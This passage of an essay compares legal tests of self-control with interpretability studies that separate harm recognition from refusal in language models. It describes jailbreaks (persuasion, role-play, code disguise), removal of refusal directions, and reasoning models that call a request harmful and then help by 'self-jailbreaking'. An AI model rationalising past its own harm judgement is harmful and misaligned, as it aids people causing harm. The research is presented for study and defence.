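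The comparison with detention orders counts against the claim that experts know nothing about self-control. But it isn't exact, because a detention order depends on how a person tends to behave, while an excuse depends on what he could have done on one occasion.

### The policeman at the elbow

Some lawyers thought they had a simple way to find out whether an impulse was irresistible. Baron Bramwell, an English judge, described it in 1874 to the House of Commons committee considering whether to add control to the insanity test. He had once tried a man named Dove for murdering his wife. A defence witness said that Dove had earlier shot a cat under an irresistible impulse. Bramwell asked whether the presence of a policeman would have restrained Dove, and the witness said yes. Bramwell replied that an uncontrollable impulse was then one that acts on a man "when a policeman is not present".

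American lawyers usually trace the policeman-at-the-elbow test to a military case, *United States v. Kunak* (1954). The test is appealing because it replaces a hidden mental state with a question about behaviour. If the accused would have stopped in front of an officer, he was able to stop, and the absence of an officer did not remove that ability. Kant made the same argument in 1788 about a man who calls his lust irresistible. Kant had no doubt that the man would control his lust if a gallows stood in front of the house, ready to hang him as soon as he had satisfied it.

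The policeman test imagines an officer at one's elbow, which is a far stronger incentive than people normally have. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, describe a woman whose fear of public places is so severe that only an imminent threat of death would make her leave home. In a similar example of Mele's, a man will not go out even for his daughter's wedding, though he would if the house were on fire. It would be strange to conclude from this that he could have attended the wedding. The policeman test has the same defect, since courts applying it would convict anyone who regained self-control only when facing certain and immediate arrest.

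The policeman-at-the-elbow test would excuse hardly anyone. Most people who would commit a crime in front of an officer either do not grasp what is happening, in which case the M'Naghten test may already excuse them, or do not mind being caught. The test can also wrongly excuse people in the second group, who may have been able to refrain. James Hadfield hoped to be executed for shooting at George III, so the threat of the gallows, which Kant used as a test of self-control, would have encouraged him. His indifference to arrest was evidence of his delusion and of what he wanted, but it did not show whether he could have refrained.

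### Receptivity and reactivity

The philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza stated the idea behind the policeman test more carefully in a 1998 book. They divide responsiveness to reasons into receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. Brink and Nelkin distinguish three degrees of responsiveness, which can apply to either ability or both.

| Degree | What the person does when there is sufficient reason to act | Someone who would stop only for a policeman |
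|---|---|---|
| Strong | Always recognises the reason and acts on it | Does not meet it, but neither does anyone who has ever knowingly done wrong |
| Moderate | Regularly recognises the reason and acts on it | Probably does not meet it |
| Weak | Recognises the reason and acts on it in at least one possible situation | Meets it |

Strong responsiveness cannot be the standard for blame, because it would excuse every weak-willed thief. Fischer and Ravizza require moderate receptivity but only weak reactivity. A responsible person must recognise reasons fairly regularly, but he need only be someone who would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. They justify the difference by arguing that reactivity is "all of a piece". If Webb can respond to one reason for stopping, such as the officer's presence, he has the capacity to respond to others, and on the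 day he failed to use it.

Brink and Nelkin have two objections to Fischer and Ravizza's claim about reactivity, that a single success in acting on reasons proves a general ability to do so. First, a single success in recognising reasons should then equally prove a general ability to recognise them, which Fischer and Ravizza do not accept. A man who sees that he must not hit his mother may still be unable to see what is wrong with hitting a stranger. Second, Brink and Nelkin say the claim is an unsupported assumption about psychology, and the woman who cannot leave home is a counterexample. They would require moderate reactivity, judged against situations like the one the person was in. They would assess whether someone could have overcome a fear by how she copes with fears of a similar kind and strength.

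For Webb, this means looking at ordinary reasons to stop. If he had held back before when a visitor was in the house, or when he thought of his children, he has a much weaker excuse than a man whom only a gun would have stopped.

Brink and Nelkin group Morse with Kant because he wrote that an addict can resist a craving at gunpoint. Morse rejects this reading and says the example shows only that taking a drug, unlike a reflex or a convulsion, is an action that responds to incentives. He agrees that a fair test of control would consider what people can do in ordinary surroundings, without extreme threats. So the best-known opponent of control tests and their leading defenders both consider the policeman test too harsh.

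Fischer and Ravizza also differ from Brink, Nelkin and Morse in applying their conditions to the mechanism that produced an act rather than to the whole person. This choice rarely affects the verdict for human beings, but it could matter more for a chat service, where a classifier may detect a harm while the model that writes the answer continues writing. Someone who judges only the model and someone who judges the whole service may disagree about whether anything was responsive to the harm.

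### Whether loss of control is really loss of reason

Morse's more ambitious objection is that defenders of the control test have never identified a failure of control that is not a failure of rationality. A person with a phobia cannot judge the danger accurately. Severe depression distorts a person's view of his worth and his options. People with frontal brain damage act impulsively because they cannot attend to future consequences. An addict at the height of a craving can think only of satisfying it. Where these people deserve an excuse, a sensible cognitive test would provide one. In an earlier essay, Morse challenged other scholars to explain, in the ordinary language of beliefs and desires, why a rational person would be unable to control himself, and he says that none of those who responded tried.

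Morse's best example is Andrea Yates, who drowned her five children in a bath in Texas. She believed that she was corrupting them and that Satan would torture them for eternity if they lived. Yates knew that killing them was a crime, and a jury convicted her. Some critics said Texas needed a control test. Morse thinks her beliefs were the problem, since she was convinced that she was doing the right thing. An error at the first trial led to a second, where another jury acquitted her under the same knowledge test.

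The same history can also be used against Morse. He says that little or no injustice results from doing without a control test, but this depends on juries reading the cognitive test generously, and the first jury did not. Morse and Hoffman (2007), in *The Uneasy Entente between Legal Insanity and Mens Rea*, hold that the human capacity for rationality is the key to debates about responsibility. Rationality covers much more than knowing that an act is wrong, but most statutes that dropped the control test kept only a test of that knowledge.

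Some courts have widened the test of knowledge themselves. Yannoulidis (2003), in *Mental Illness, Rationality, and Criminal Responsibility*, explains that an uncontrollable impulse is no defence in itself at common law in Australia, but may be evidence that the defendant did not know that his act was wrong. Australia's High Court has also taken knowledge to include an ability to reason about the act "with a moderate degree of sense and composure". Yannoulidis proposes a further reform, which would excuse people whose mental impairment left them unable to think of the reasons that people are expected to regard as sufficient for refraining. Under this proposal, Webb would be acquitted if his urge had driven every such reason from his mind, but not if he could list the reasons as he raised the weapon and they made no difference.

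The argument depends on whether that last defendant can exist. Brink and Nelkin think he can, because judging and acting rely on different things. People often judge correctly what is best and then follow some other desire. In ordinary weakness of will, they could have done better. But the capacity to form an intention from one's judgement, and to carry it out despite distraction and temptation, requires reasonable control over one's emotions and appetites, and illness or injury can damage that control separately from judgement. Phobias seem to support this view. A man may know that a balcony is safe and still be unable to step onto it, so a false estimate of the danger does not explain every case.

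Part of the disagreement is verbal. Brink and Nelkin observe that one could define a rational person as someone who controls his appetites well enough to act on his judgement. Control would then be part of rationality, and a separate control test would be redundant by definition, but Webb's lawyer would still have to persuade a jury of the same facts.

The Australian scholars Simon Bronitt and Bernadette McSherry make the stronger factual claim that the mind does not have separate compartments for thought and will, so no one's control can be seriously impaired without some impairment of understanding. Bastani and Gavaghan answer with two American studies from places where the insanity defence included both tests.

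In the smaller study, by Robert Wettstein and colleagues, four forensic psychiatrists carried out 164 sanity evaluations and concluded that 24 per cent of the defendants met only the control test. Janet Warren and colleagues examined 5,175 evaluations from a ten-year period and found that 9 per cent of defendants met only the control test, while 57 per cent met both tests. Bastani and Gavaghan do not say whether these are percentages of everyone evaluated or only of those whom the examiners thought insane, so the 9 per cent represents at most about 466 people in ten years.

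These numbers are evidence against the view that the two failures always occur together, at least in the examiners' judgment. They do not establish that the examiners were right, because the reliability of such opinions is itself in dispute. Nor do they refute Morse, who could reply that a broad test of rationality would have covered the same people. The gap between 9 and 24 per cent may be due to differences between the defendants or between the examiners' habits.

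Ogloff's experiment with jurors and Steadman's study of California's return to M'Naghten suggest that verdicts may depend little on whether the insanity defense includes a control test. Morse also believes that the wording matters little, because jurors can read words such as "know" and "appreciate" narrowly or broadly. If so, abolishing control tests probably prevented few acquittals, and restoring them would probably produce few.

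### Deterrence and abuse

English judges objected to the control test long before psychiatrists did, and for different reasons. In 1863, in *R v Burton*, Mr Justice Wightman called the idea of an uncontrollable impulse "a most dangerous doctrine" that would be fatal to the security of life. In 1925, Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, called it a "fantastic theory" that would be "merely subversive" if it became law. At about that time, a committee under Lord Justice Atkin proposed to excuse people whose mental disease had deprived them of any power to resist an impulse. Ten of the twelve High Court judges who considered the proposal opposed it.

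Their fear was partly about deterrence. If the law excuses people who cannot resist, others may try less hard to resist, or may hope to pass off an ordinary temptation as an illness. Threatening Webb would have been useless if he could not respond to threats, but punishing him might still strengthen the warning to Cole. The Canadian legal scholar Gerry Ferguson has a milder version of this worry. He thinks an insanity test should in principle consider both capacities, but that a low threshold would damage the public's expectation that people answer for what they do.

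The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard reply. A court that imprisons a man to deter others is using him for the benefit of society, and Hart held that it is wrong to punish people, even for that benefit, if they lacked the normal capacities to obey the law or "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities". Brink and Nelkin build their theory on that phrase. They hold that a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing requires cognitive capacity, volitional capacity and a situation that leaves room to use them. Someone who drives a getaway car because a robber has threatened his family may have both capacities in full and still have an excuse. The M'Naghten test covers only a lack of cognitive capacity.

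Even some people who share this theory's aims criticize it. Morse says that "fair opportunity" adds nothing once one has listed the conditions of responsibility. He has a point, because the phrase does not by itself prove that control belongs on the list. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink's version cannot explain why ignorance of wrongdoing matters morally. A person who could have known that an act was wrong may not have known it, and a theory about capacities has difficulty explaining why that ignorance should count in his favour.

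Brink and Nelkin would excuse a dangerous man who could not control himself but still allow the state to detain him, so long as it did not blame or punish him. This meets much of Wightman's concern about public safety, though it also means that a defendant whose defence succeeds may lose his liberty for a long time.

Defendants can also feign delusions, and jurors can disbelieve them. Maxwell Tobin, charged in New Zealand with importing heroin, said he was a divine figure with a mission to save the world by showing young people how to use drugs. Medical experts testified that he had schizophrenia, and the prosecution did not challenge them. The judge told the jurors that they still had to decide whether the illness had kept him from knowing his acts were wrong, and pointed them to an earlier statement in which Tobin had accepted that taking drugs was evil. The jury convicted him.

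A harder problem is how to limit the excuse. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a person for being an addict, and several justices suggested that addiction is beyond the addict's control. States could still punish addicts for taking drugs. Morse and Hoffman observe that the Court never explained why taking the drug was any more within an addict's control than being addicted. Six years later, in *Powell v. Texas*, a chronic alcoholic argued that he could not help being drunk in public. The Court upheld his conviction, and the leading opinion left the conditions of criminal responsibility to the states. If he had won, the Constitution might have required an excuse for a very large number of offenders.

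A court can limit the excuse by looking at what the person did earlier. Morse argues that an addict has a duty, while his craving is weak, to take precautions for when it is strong. If he fails to take them, he may be responsible for later harm even though he could not have refrained when he caused it. Brink makes a similar point about a driver who gets drunk knowing he will have to drive home. If Webb had felt the urge for weeks and had calm days on which he could have gone to a doctor, a court could blame him for not going.

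A person who loses control is also the one who should have taken precautions earlier, but with an AI model that duty usually falls on someone else. A company can test a model before offering it to the public, and if the model fails to refuse, the company can withhold the model or add a classifier. The reasoning about precautions therefore supports holding the company responsible, whatever one decides about the model's own capacities.

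### What the dispute establishes about people

Both sides accept that people differ in their ability to act on their judgement and that illness or injury can greatly reduce it. They also accept that someone who can explain why an act is wrong may find it extraordinarily hard not to commit it. Morse opposes a control test for now, but says the law should adopt one once researchers can define and measure an independent capacity for control, because it would be unfair to punish people whose reasoning is sound but who find self-control "supremely difficult".

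No one has proven that control can fail completely while judgement stays fully intact. The closest cases, such as Gage's, show more clearly that control was very difficult than that it was impossible, and in many others, including Yates's, the person's beliefs were also badly disordered. Webb, who has perfect knowledge and no control, is a useful figure for comparing legal tests, but real defendants are unlikely to have one capacity in full and lack the other entirely.

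Both capacities come in degrees, so a choice between only full guilt and complete acquittal suits them poorly. Morse and Brink agree that the law should have an intermediate verdict of partial responsibility, with a lighter punishment. How many levels it should have depends on what courts can manage in practice. The Netherlands tried a scale with five levels of responsibility, which did not work, and Morse doubts that courts could fairly manage even two levels between the extremes.

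## Experiments that separate recognising harm from refusing

Morse's condition for accepting a control test is that self-control can be measured separately from reasoning, and nobody can yet do this for Webb. Researchers can come closer with a language model, because they can read the numbers it computes for a request, change some of them and run the request again. Several experiments since 2025 have used this method to test whether recognising harm and refusing depend on different things inside a model.

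### How a direction can stand for a concept

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list can serve as the coordinates of a point in space.

To find a direction for harmfulness, researchers give the model a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones. They record the activations at the same layer and token position each time, average each group and subtract:

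direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

Suppose a model held only two numbers per token, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction runs along the first number. A new request at (4, 9) would count as harmful, because its first number is closer to 5 than to 1 and its second number has no effect.

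Researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs. If the answer changes, this is evidence that the direction influences what the model does. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that each of 13 open chat models had one direction that controlled whether it refused.

### Two positions in the prompt

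Zhao and colleagues had reason to doubt the common assumption among researchers that the refusal direction also represented harmfulness. A chat service wraps each request in a template, which puts a few formatting tokens after the user's last word. When the researchers removed those tokens, models refused far fewer harmful requests, although the requests had not changed. Refusal therefore seemed to form after the model had processed the whole request.

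They therefore compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the entire prompt. They used requests without jailbreaks and focused mainly on harmful requests that a model wrongly accepted and harmless ones that it wrongly refused.

Zhao and colleagues found that requests grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction. A harmful request that the model went on to accept lay closer to other harmful requests there than to harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, requests grouped by whether the model would accept or refuse them, so the same request lay among the harmless ones that it accepted. Of the neighbouring positions the researchers checked, the last token of the instruction was the only one where requests grouped by harmfulness in every model.

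The researchers acknowledged another possible explanation for this pattern. The activations at the end of the prompt might also represent harmfulness, but wrongly, and the model might accept a harmful request because it mistakes the request for a harmless one. To rule this out, they had to change the activations and observe the effect.

### The reply inversion task

Steering a model along either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so researchers cannot tell from a refusal alone whether the model is recognising harm or only refusing. Zhao and colleagues devised a task in which the two should produce opposite words.

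1. They put a request, such as making a cake, into a sentence about what the user wants.
2. They add the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. They run the prompt unchanged and record the answer.
4. They run it again while steering along one direction, and then again with the other.

| Request | Answer without steering | After a shift along the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
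|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (shift towards harmful) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (shift towards harmless) | No |

In an ordinary conversation, adding the harm direction makes a model refuse a harmless request. In this experiment, adding it makes the model answer "Certainly", a word that models normally use when they agree to help. These results are convincing because a direction that merely triggered refusals would not have this effect.

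The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it mostly leaves the model's judgement of harm alone, since the answer about the cake stays "No". But that answer was already "No", so a push towards refusal had nothing to change. In the bomb example the answer changes to "No", which taken literally means that making a bomb could not cause harm. The researchers suggest that the refusal direction triggers words of refusal whatever those words mean in context. That would account for both rows of the table, but then the task cannot show whether the model's judgement changed, because the push towards "No" would hide any change.

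A reader raised a related objection under the researchers' online summary of the paper. The reader argued that declining to answer is different from answering "No", so a direction that produces "No" may not produce real refusal. The reply conceded that the effect may be shallower than "true refusal". It left open whether models have any general concept of declining, or whether their refusal is only the output of certain words.

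A model that apologises and stops may be doing something much simpler than refraining, which matters for the comparison with volitional capacity. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that handle both images and text, scores recognition and refusal separately for this reason. A response that declines without indicating why the request is dangerous counts as a "blind refusal". One that identifies the danger and helps anyway counts as "informed compliance", and only this kind resembles Webb.

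### Harm signals that went unused

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm direction into a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the group its activations fall into. They tested it on jailbreaks that had succeeded, including requests that used persuasion. For the model Qwen2, Latent Guard identified 75 per cent of the persuasion prompts as harmful. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta trained to detect harmful requests, identified 17.8 per cent.

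In about three-quarters of these cases, the model's activations contained enough information to identify the request as harmful, but the model helped anyway. The knowledge, if that is the right word, was in the system, but nothing acted on it. A company running the model could have read the activations and blocked the answer, but a business that only sends requests to another company's model could not, because it never sees them.

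Latent Guard's 75 per cent detection rate is one of its best results, and it does not account for false alarms on harmless prompts. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) reports that one published safety classifier ranked harmful requests above harmless ones 94 per cent of the time. But when its threshold was strict enough to flag only 1 per cent of harmless requests, it caught 30 per cent of the harmful ones. Directions that Llorente-Saguer fitted to the activations of 12 small models caught about 80 per cent on average under the same limit. A court considering whether a careful company would have used such a detector would need to know both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate.

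The harm signal can also remain when a model stops refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on this signal. Llorente-Saguer could detect harmful requests almost equally well in ordinary chat models and in versions from which other people had removed the refusal direction.

One explanation is that models acquire the two abilities at different stages. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and refuse some of them. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their later versions. Harmfulness was already readable in the base models, and the later training did not make it systematically easier to read. In all 18 pairs, however, that training strengthened the processing that pushes a model towards words of refusal when a request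 is harmful. *SafeDepth* (2026) similarly reports that harmful intent is readable partway through a model, but that later processing can still reverse the outcome.

Weng and colleagues also examined six models that reason before answering. The harm signal stayed readable throughout the reasoning, but the strong push towards refusal came only at the start of the answer. This is consistent with cases where a model describes a request as harmful in its reasoning and then helps with it.

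If this account is right, a model gets its ability to recognise harm largely from the text it learns from, and its ability to refuse largely from a developer's deliberate training. The developer then has a closer connection with a failure to refuse than anyone has with Webb's loss of control. (Weng and colleagues measured refusal by the model's tendency towards particular words, so the objection about refusal words applies to their results too.)

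### Removing the ability to produce harm

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, changed a model's parameters, the fixed numbers that training sets and that determine how the model computes its activations. They first collected harmful answers from a version of the model that no longer refused. For each parameter they then estimated how much harder those answers would be to produce if the parameter were zero:

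importance = parameter × rate at which the model's error on the harmful answer changes with that parameter

The sign of the result shows whether a parameter helps to produce the answer or works against it. The researchers zeroed the parameters that helped most, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks.

Removing about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of a model's parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, sharply reduced harmful output. In one test, which combined translated requests with a role-playing jailbreak, the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 0.337 to 0.002 on a scale where 1 means a fully harmful answer. The method was less effective against some attacks. When a very long prompt full of harmful examples preceded the request, the smallest model's score fell only from 0.425 to 0.239. Removing the same number of randomly chosen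 parameters of similar size had almost no effect, so the choice of parameters mattered.

The damage also spread across types of harm. Parameters that the researchers identified from answers about malware also supported hate speech and instructions for physical violence. By contrast, they could not remove factual knowledge without damaging the model's other abilities in proportion.

After the removal, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model still identified nearly all harmful requests, and its explanations scored 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6. But it also called 32 per cent of harmless requests harmful, up from 2 per cent. The researchers often had to get past the models' refusals to observe that they could recognise and explain harm, because the altered models refused even to explain why a request was harmful. The Llama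 model also refused 70 per cent of ordinary questions about personal finance.

Orgad and colleagues describe the parameters as necessary for much of the harmful output but not sufficient, since a model that kept only these parameters would not work at all. Removing them did not erase what the model had learned about dangerous subjects. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, although some had the form of harmful advice without useful content.

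The experiment by Orgad and colleagues is good evidence that recognising harm and producing it depend on partly different parameters, but it does not isolate a capacity to refrain. A man with paralysed hands may know that strangling is wrong and be unable to do it, but the paralysis has not improved his self-control. The experiment similarly removed much of the model's means of causing harm, whereas a control test concerns someone who has the means and cannot hold back.

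They addressed that question more directly by removing parameters that support refusal. This separated refusal from recognition less clearly, because harmful output rose but recognition of harm also got worse. After one version of this change, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identified only 18 per cent of harmful requests as harmful, down from 99 per cent. When asked why helping someone to pirate software would be harmful, it replied that the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. This resembles Bronitt and McSherry's claim that people's control cannot fail badly without some damage to their understanding.

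Llorente-Saguer found that the harm signal survives the removal of refusal. This may seem to contradict Orgad and colleagues' result, but the two studies used different methods and models, and they measured different things. Llorente-Saguer used an outside program to read the activations, while Orgad and colleagues asked the model for its verdict. A researcher may easily find a signal in the activations that doesn't affect the model's own answers. Anyone who wants to prove that a model "knew" would have to say which kind of evidence they mean.

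### Strengthening the link

*HARC* approaches the separation as a fault that developers can repair. Its method trains a model so that the harm and refusal directions become active together. For each harmful request, the training measures how strongly the activations point in each direction and imposes a penalty if either score is below a minimum, *m*:

penalty = max(0, *m* − harm score) + max(0, *m* − refusal score)

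For a harmless request, the training penalises the model if either score is above zero. It applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the model's answer, because some jailbreaks hide the harm from the model only at first. In two of the three kinds of jailbreak the researchers examined, strong signals for both harm and refusal appeared once the model had begun writing the harmful answer, but too late to change its course.

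The training reduced the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43.0 to 9.2 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 63.2 to 13.3 per cent on Qwen-2.5-7B, without making the models much more cautious in general. Llama's refusals fell from 10.9 to 3.5 per cent on a test of safe requests that sound dangerous, though they rose from 7.4 to 8.1 per cent on another test. Conventional refusal training on the same data also made Llama harder to jailbreak, but more than doubled its refusals on the first test.

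The method can strengthen a harm signal only where one exists. Some jailbreaks disguise a request as computer code, and the models' activations then resemble those for a harmless request. The method reduced the success rate of these jailbreaks on Llama only from 35 to 29 per cent. In criminal law terms, such cases resemble a failure of knowledge, which better control cannot fix. The improvement was much greater for persuasion and role-playing jailbreaks, where a harm signal was often present.

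In a negligence case, these results make it harder for a developer to argue that a model's failure to refuse was unavoidable. Microsoft has published the additional parameters for both models on the *HARC* download page, so anyone who runs either model can use them. But the research dates from July 2026, and a careful company might reasonably want to test it on its own model first. Someone with access to the parameters can also undo the improvement with a little further training, and responsibility for a later failure might then lie with that person.

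### Whether a direction is knowledge

A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may reflect something other than harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of several models. The classifiers were more than 98 per cent accurate on requests from their training datasets, but they often failed on requests from other datasets. The accuracy of one classifier, which used the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, fell from 99.4 per cent to 0.5 per cent on an unfamiliar set of harmful requests.

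Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by rewriting harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The classifiers still labelled most of the new requests malicious, but became much more accurate when the researchers rephrased the requests. Dangerous-sounding words also misled the classifiers, as in a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a program. A much simpler program that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original data. The classifiers had apparently learned how people phrase harmful requests in these collections, so they are poor evidence that the model knew a request was harmful.

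This objection is serious for any claim that rests only on a classifier's accuracy, but it applies less directly to Zhao and colleagues. Wang and colleagues mostly used the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal to be the main influence. In the reply inversion task, a shift along the harm direction also changed the model's answer to a question about harm, so the model evidently uses whatever that direction represents. This doesn't show that the model judges harm well, because a model that relied on suspicious phrasing would also change its answer if researchers strengthened the signal for that phrasing.

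Llorente-Saguer removed one such shortcut from the data. In one collection, nearly all the harmful requests ended with a full stop and most of the harmless ones did not, so punctuation alone could almost separate them. The directions then worked well on three collections of harmful requests that were not used to fit them. But two ways of reading the activations at the same layer gave directions 73 degrees apart, and both could detect harmful requests. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the method finds a direction specific to the way one looks for it "rather than a unique computational feature". A lawyer therefore could not use such a direction to show where a model stores its knowledge of harm.

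Even a perfect harm signal would not amount to knowledge of wrongness, because many harmful acts, such as a surgeon's incision, are not wrong. The question in the reply inversion task is whether a request could cause harm. These experiments do not test whether a model distinguishes what is dangerous from what is forbidden or immoral. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm direction varies across categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent, so there may be no single signal for "this is wrong".

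Steering experiments give only limited evidence of control. They can make a model refuse almost anything, but they do so through an outside intervention far stronger than anything in a normal conversation. The policeman-at-the-elbow test has the same defect. Without steering, and before its extra training, Llama-3.1-8B resisted a little over half of the jailbreaks in *HARC*. This shows that it could refuse, but it is unclear whether it did so regularly enough to meet Brink's standard.

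These doubts matter most for blaming the model itself and less for a company's liability, because a warning can be useful without any understanding behind it. A smoke alarm has no understanding of fire, but an owner who ignores one has still been warned. However, someone has to install the alarm first, and a harm signal in a model's activations likewise warns nobody until a developer or deployer builds something to read it.

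### Model size and frontier systems

All of these experiments used models whose parameters are public, and most of the models were small. Llorente-Saguer describes the three models in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments as having seven to eight billion parameters. Llorente-Saguer's own experiments used models with between half a billion and nine billion. In their main experiments, Orgad and colleagues used models with up to 32 billion parameters, and Weng and colleagues used models with up to 27 billion. *HARC* tested the largest model, which had 72 billion.

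Within the range of sizes tested, the separation does not disappear as models grow. Orgad and colleagues found that, across four sizes of Qwen model, the parameters for harmful output were inseparable from the rest at 1.5 billion parameters but easier to isolate in the larger versions. In *HARC*, the layers where the harm and refusal directions separate most clearly were at about the same relative position in Llama models with eight and 70 billion parameters. Requests disguised as code succeeded 69 per cent of the time against the larger model and 35 per cent against the smaller one. The new training reduced the larger model's rate to 24 per cent.

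Nobody has published the same measurements for the leading commercial systems, and *HARC* lists closed models as untested. Those systems have had more elaborate safety training, which could have tied recognition and refusal more closely. Without access to activations, outside researchers can only compare a model's statements with its actions, as *SEAM* (2026) does with agents that carry out harms they had said should be stopped. The developers of closed models can run the internal experiments, so if a lawsuit depended on whether such a model had recognised a harm before helping with it, the claimant would probably have to get the evidence from the company being sued.

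## Reasoning models that call a request harmful and then help

Researchers usually separate recognition from refusal on purpose, by using a jailbreak or changing a model's internal numbers. Yong and Bach found that ordinary training in mathematics, science or programming can separate them by accident. After such training, models helped with harmful requests that users stated openly.

### From almost no harmful answers to most

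Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models with public parameters, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion, and compared them with the models they were developed from. Each model received the 313 harmful prompts of StrongReject, a public test set covering subjects such as hate, non-violent crime and illegal goods. The model could write 500 tokens of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI's GPT-5 then graded the answer, but not the reasoning, from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe).

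The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the prompts, and the reasoning models to between 60 and 95 per cent. These rates partly reflect a strict standard, which counted any score above 1 as harmful. A score of 2 could mean a mostly unhelpful answer that contained one significant detail.

The reasoning models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach added a question about whether each prompt was safe or unsafe, the models correctly called 95 to 99 per cent of the prompts unsafe.

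The researchers call it "self-jailbreaking" when a model reasons its way past its own safety training. The model may assume that the user is a student or a security professional, treat the request as hypothetical or fictional, cite a possible benefit of helping, or speculate about a legal exception. In more than 85 per cent of these cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal. GPT-5 classified the cases, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on 250 examples.

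But self-jailbreaking accompanied only 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The rest need another explanation.

### Measuring the effect of each sentence

To see what these sentences did inside s1.1-7B, the model from the credit card example, Yong and Bach used two directions in its activations, one for perceived harmfulness and one for compliance. They found each direction by giving the original Qwen model opposite instructions, such as always to help or always to refuse, and comparing the activations that resulted. They then scored the activations along each direction at the end of every sentence of reasoning:

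effect of a sentence = score after the sentence − score before it

One request was for help with a website that promotes white supremacy and glorifies hate crimes. The model began to plan the site, then noted that promoting hate is illegal in many places. In the next sentence it proposed a mock website for educational purposes. Later it supposed that the user was curious, writing a story or researching extremism. Perceived harmfulness tended to fall at these sentences, while compliance rose. In its final answer, the model called such a site illegal and unethical, then gave a step-by-step guide to a "mock" version.

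The score might fall only because the model moves away from the user's words over time. Yong and Bach therefore took 102 cases they had checked by hand, stopped the model at a self-jailbreaking sentence, and made it rewrite that sentence until the self-jailbreaking argument was gone. They left everything before the sentence unchanged.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
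|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking, on average | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without the argument | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Supposes that the user means well | +2.8 | −4.1 |
| Treats the request as hypothetical | +4.4 | −3.5 |
| Speculates about a legal exception | +2.6 | −1.9 |

The scores have no natural unit, so only the comparisons matter. The rewritten sentences had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the argument itself caused the change.

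The researchers also steered the model towards perceived harmfulness immediately after a self-jailbreaking sentence, and it refused more often, so the model's estimate of harm influences its answer. However, the rewriting experiment measured internal scores, so it does not show how often changing the sentence would have changed the answer.

### A failure of control or a change of judgement

Suppose a pharmacist notices that a prescription looks forged but hands over the drugs, imagining that the customer has lost the original. He was able to refuse, but he accepted a convenient story without evidence. The credit card answer has the same form. This fits Morse's view that apparent failures of control are really failures of reasoning, because the model lowers its estimate of harm before it helps, rather than keeping the full estimate and being overpowered by an urge to help.

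Other results support this interpretation. If a harmful answer depends on an argument in the model's reasoning, models should refuse more when they cannot reason, and they often do. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) cut models' reasoning short and made them answer directly, and refusals increased. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) similarly links refusal to an empty reasoning section.

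Yet the argument cannot be the whole cause, because s1.1-7B was already inclined to comply before it began reasoning. Its compliance score was high at the last token of the prompt, whereas the original Qwen model's was strongly negative. Yong and Bach later trained a repaired version without this inclination. It refused nearly all the prompts, even though about 37 per cent of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking.

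Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) independently described the same pattern that month in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They gave reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that, unlike StrongReject, includes prompts designed to trick a model. In nearly 80 per cent of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had first recognised the harm. The proportion was 93.7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model than any Yong and Bach tested, so the problem is not confined to small models.

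Mao and colleagues also sorted the cases by type. In 37 to 41 per cent, the model assumed the request had an innocent purpose. In 57 to 59 per cent, it treated a warning as enough and then answered. The warning cases look more like Webb's, because the model never withdraws its judgement that the request is harmful. Morse could reply that the model wrongly believes a warning makes its help acceptable, which is another mistake in reasoning. But that reply is available for almost any harmful answer, because a reasoning model nearly always writes something that can pass for a bad reason.

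### How much the written reasoning matters

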